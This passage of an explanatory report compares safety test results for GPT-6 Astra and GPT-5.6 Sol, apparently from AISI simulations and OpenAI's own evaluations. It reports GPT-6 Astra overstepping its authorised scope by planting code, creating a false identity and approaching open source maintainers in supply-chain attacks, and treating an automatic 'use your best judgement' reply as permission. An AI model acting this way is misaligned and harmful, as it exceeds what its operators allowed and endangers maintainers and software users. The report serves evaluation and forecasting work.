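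In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks by GPT-6 Astra in early testing, the model tried to plant code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. This more than sixfold drop was larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the main test, which was less than fivefold.

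These results also show the limits of describing failures as coherent or incoherent, because an agent can be inconsistent from one run to the next and still follow a plan steadily within each run. If GPT-6 Astra attacked in 29 per cent of the runs of every scenario, and we counted each attack as an error, its error-incoherence would be 71 per cent. Yet in a typical attack it chose a target, wrote the code, set up an identity and approached the maintainer, all for one purpose.

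### The same two models in a different order

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. OpenAI also says its alignment evaluations show that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

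Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model might learn to respect limits in situations like those in its training and still ignore them in unfamiliar ones. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which tests the company had built after training. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

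Even within AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more careful than its predecessors in one way. In the ten scenarios that provoked the most attacks, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It always received an automatic message to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated that message as permission. To judge whether GPT-6 Astra is "safer", a forecaster would have to decide how much these requests should count in its favour.

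It is much clearer which model is the better hacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra broke through AISI's hardest simulated network in all 11 runs it completed, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup mistake gave the two Astra models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the network may be harder to defeat than these results suggest.

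A forecaster can use this result to raise their estimate of GPT-6.2 Astra's $s$, the chance that an attack succeeds once it has begun. To estimate $t$, they would need to watch the model work under the instructions and restrictions its operators plan to use.
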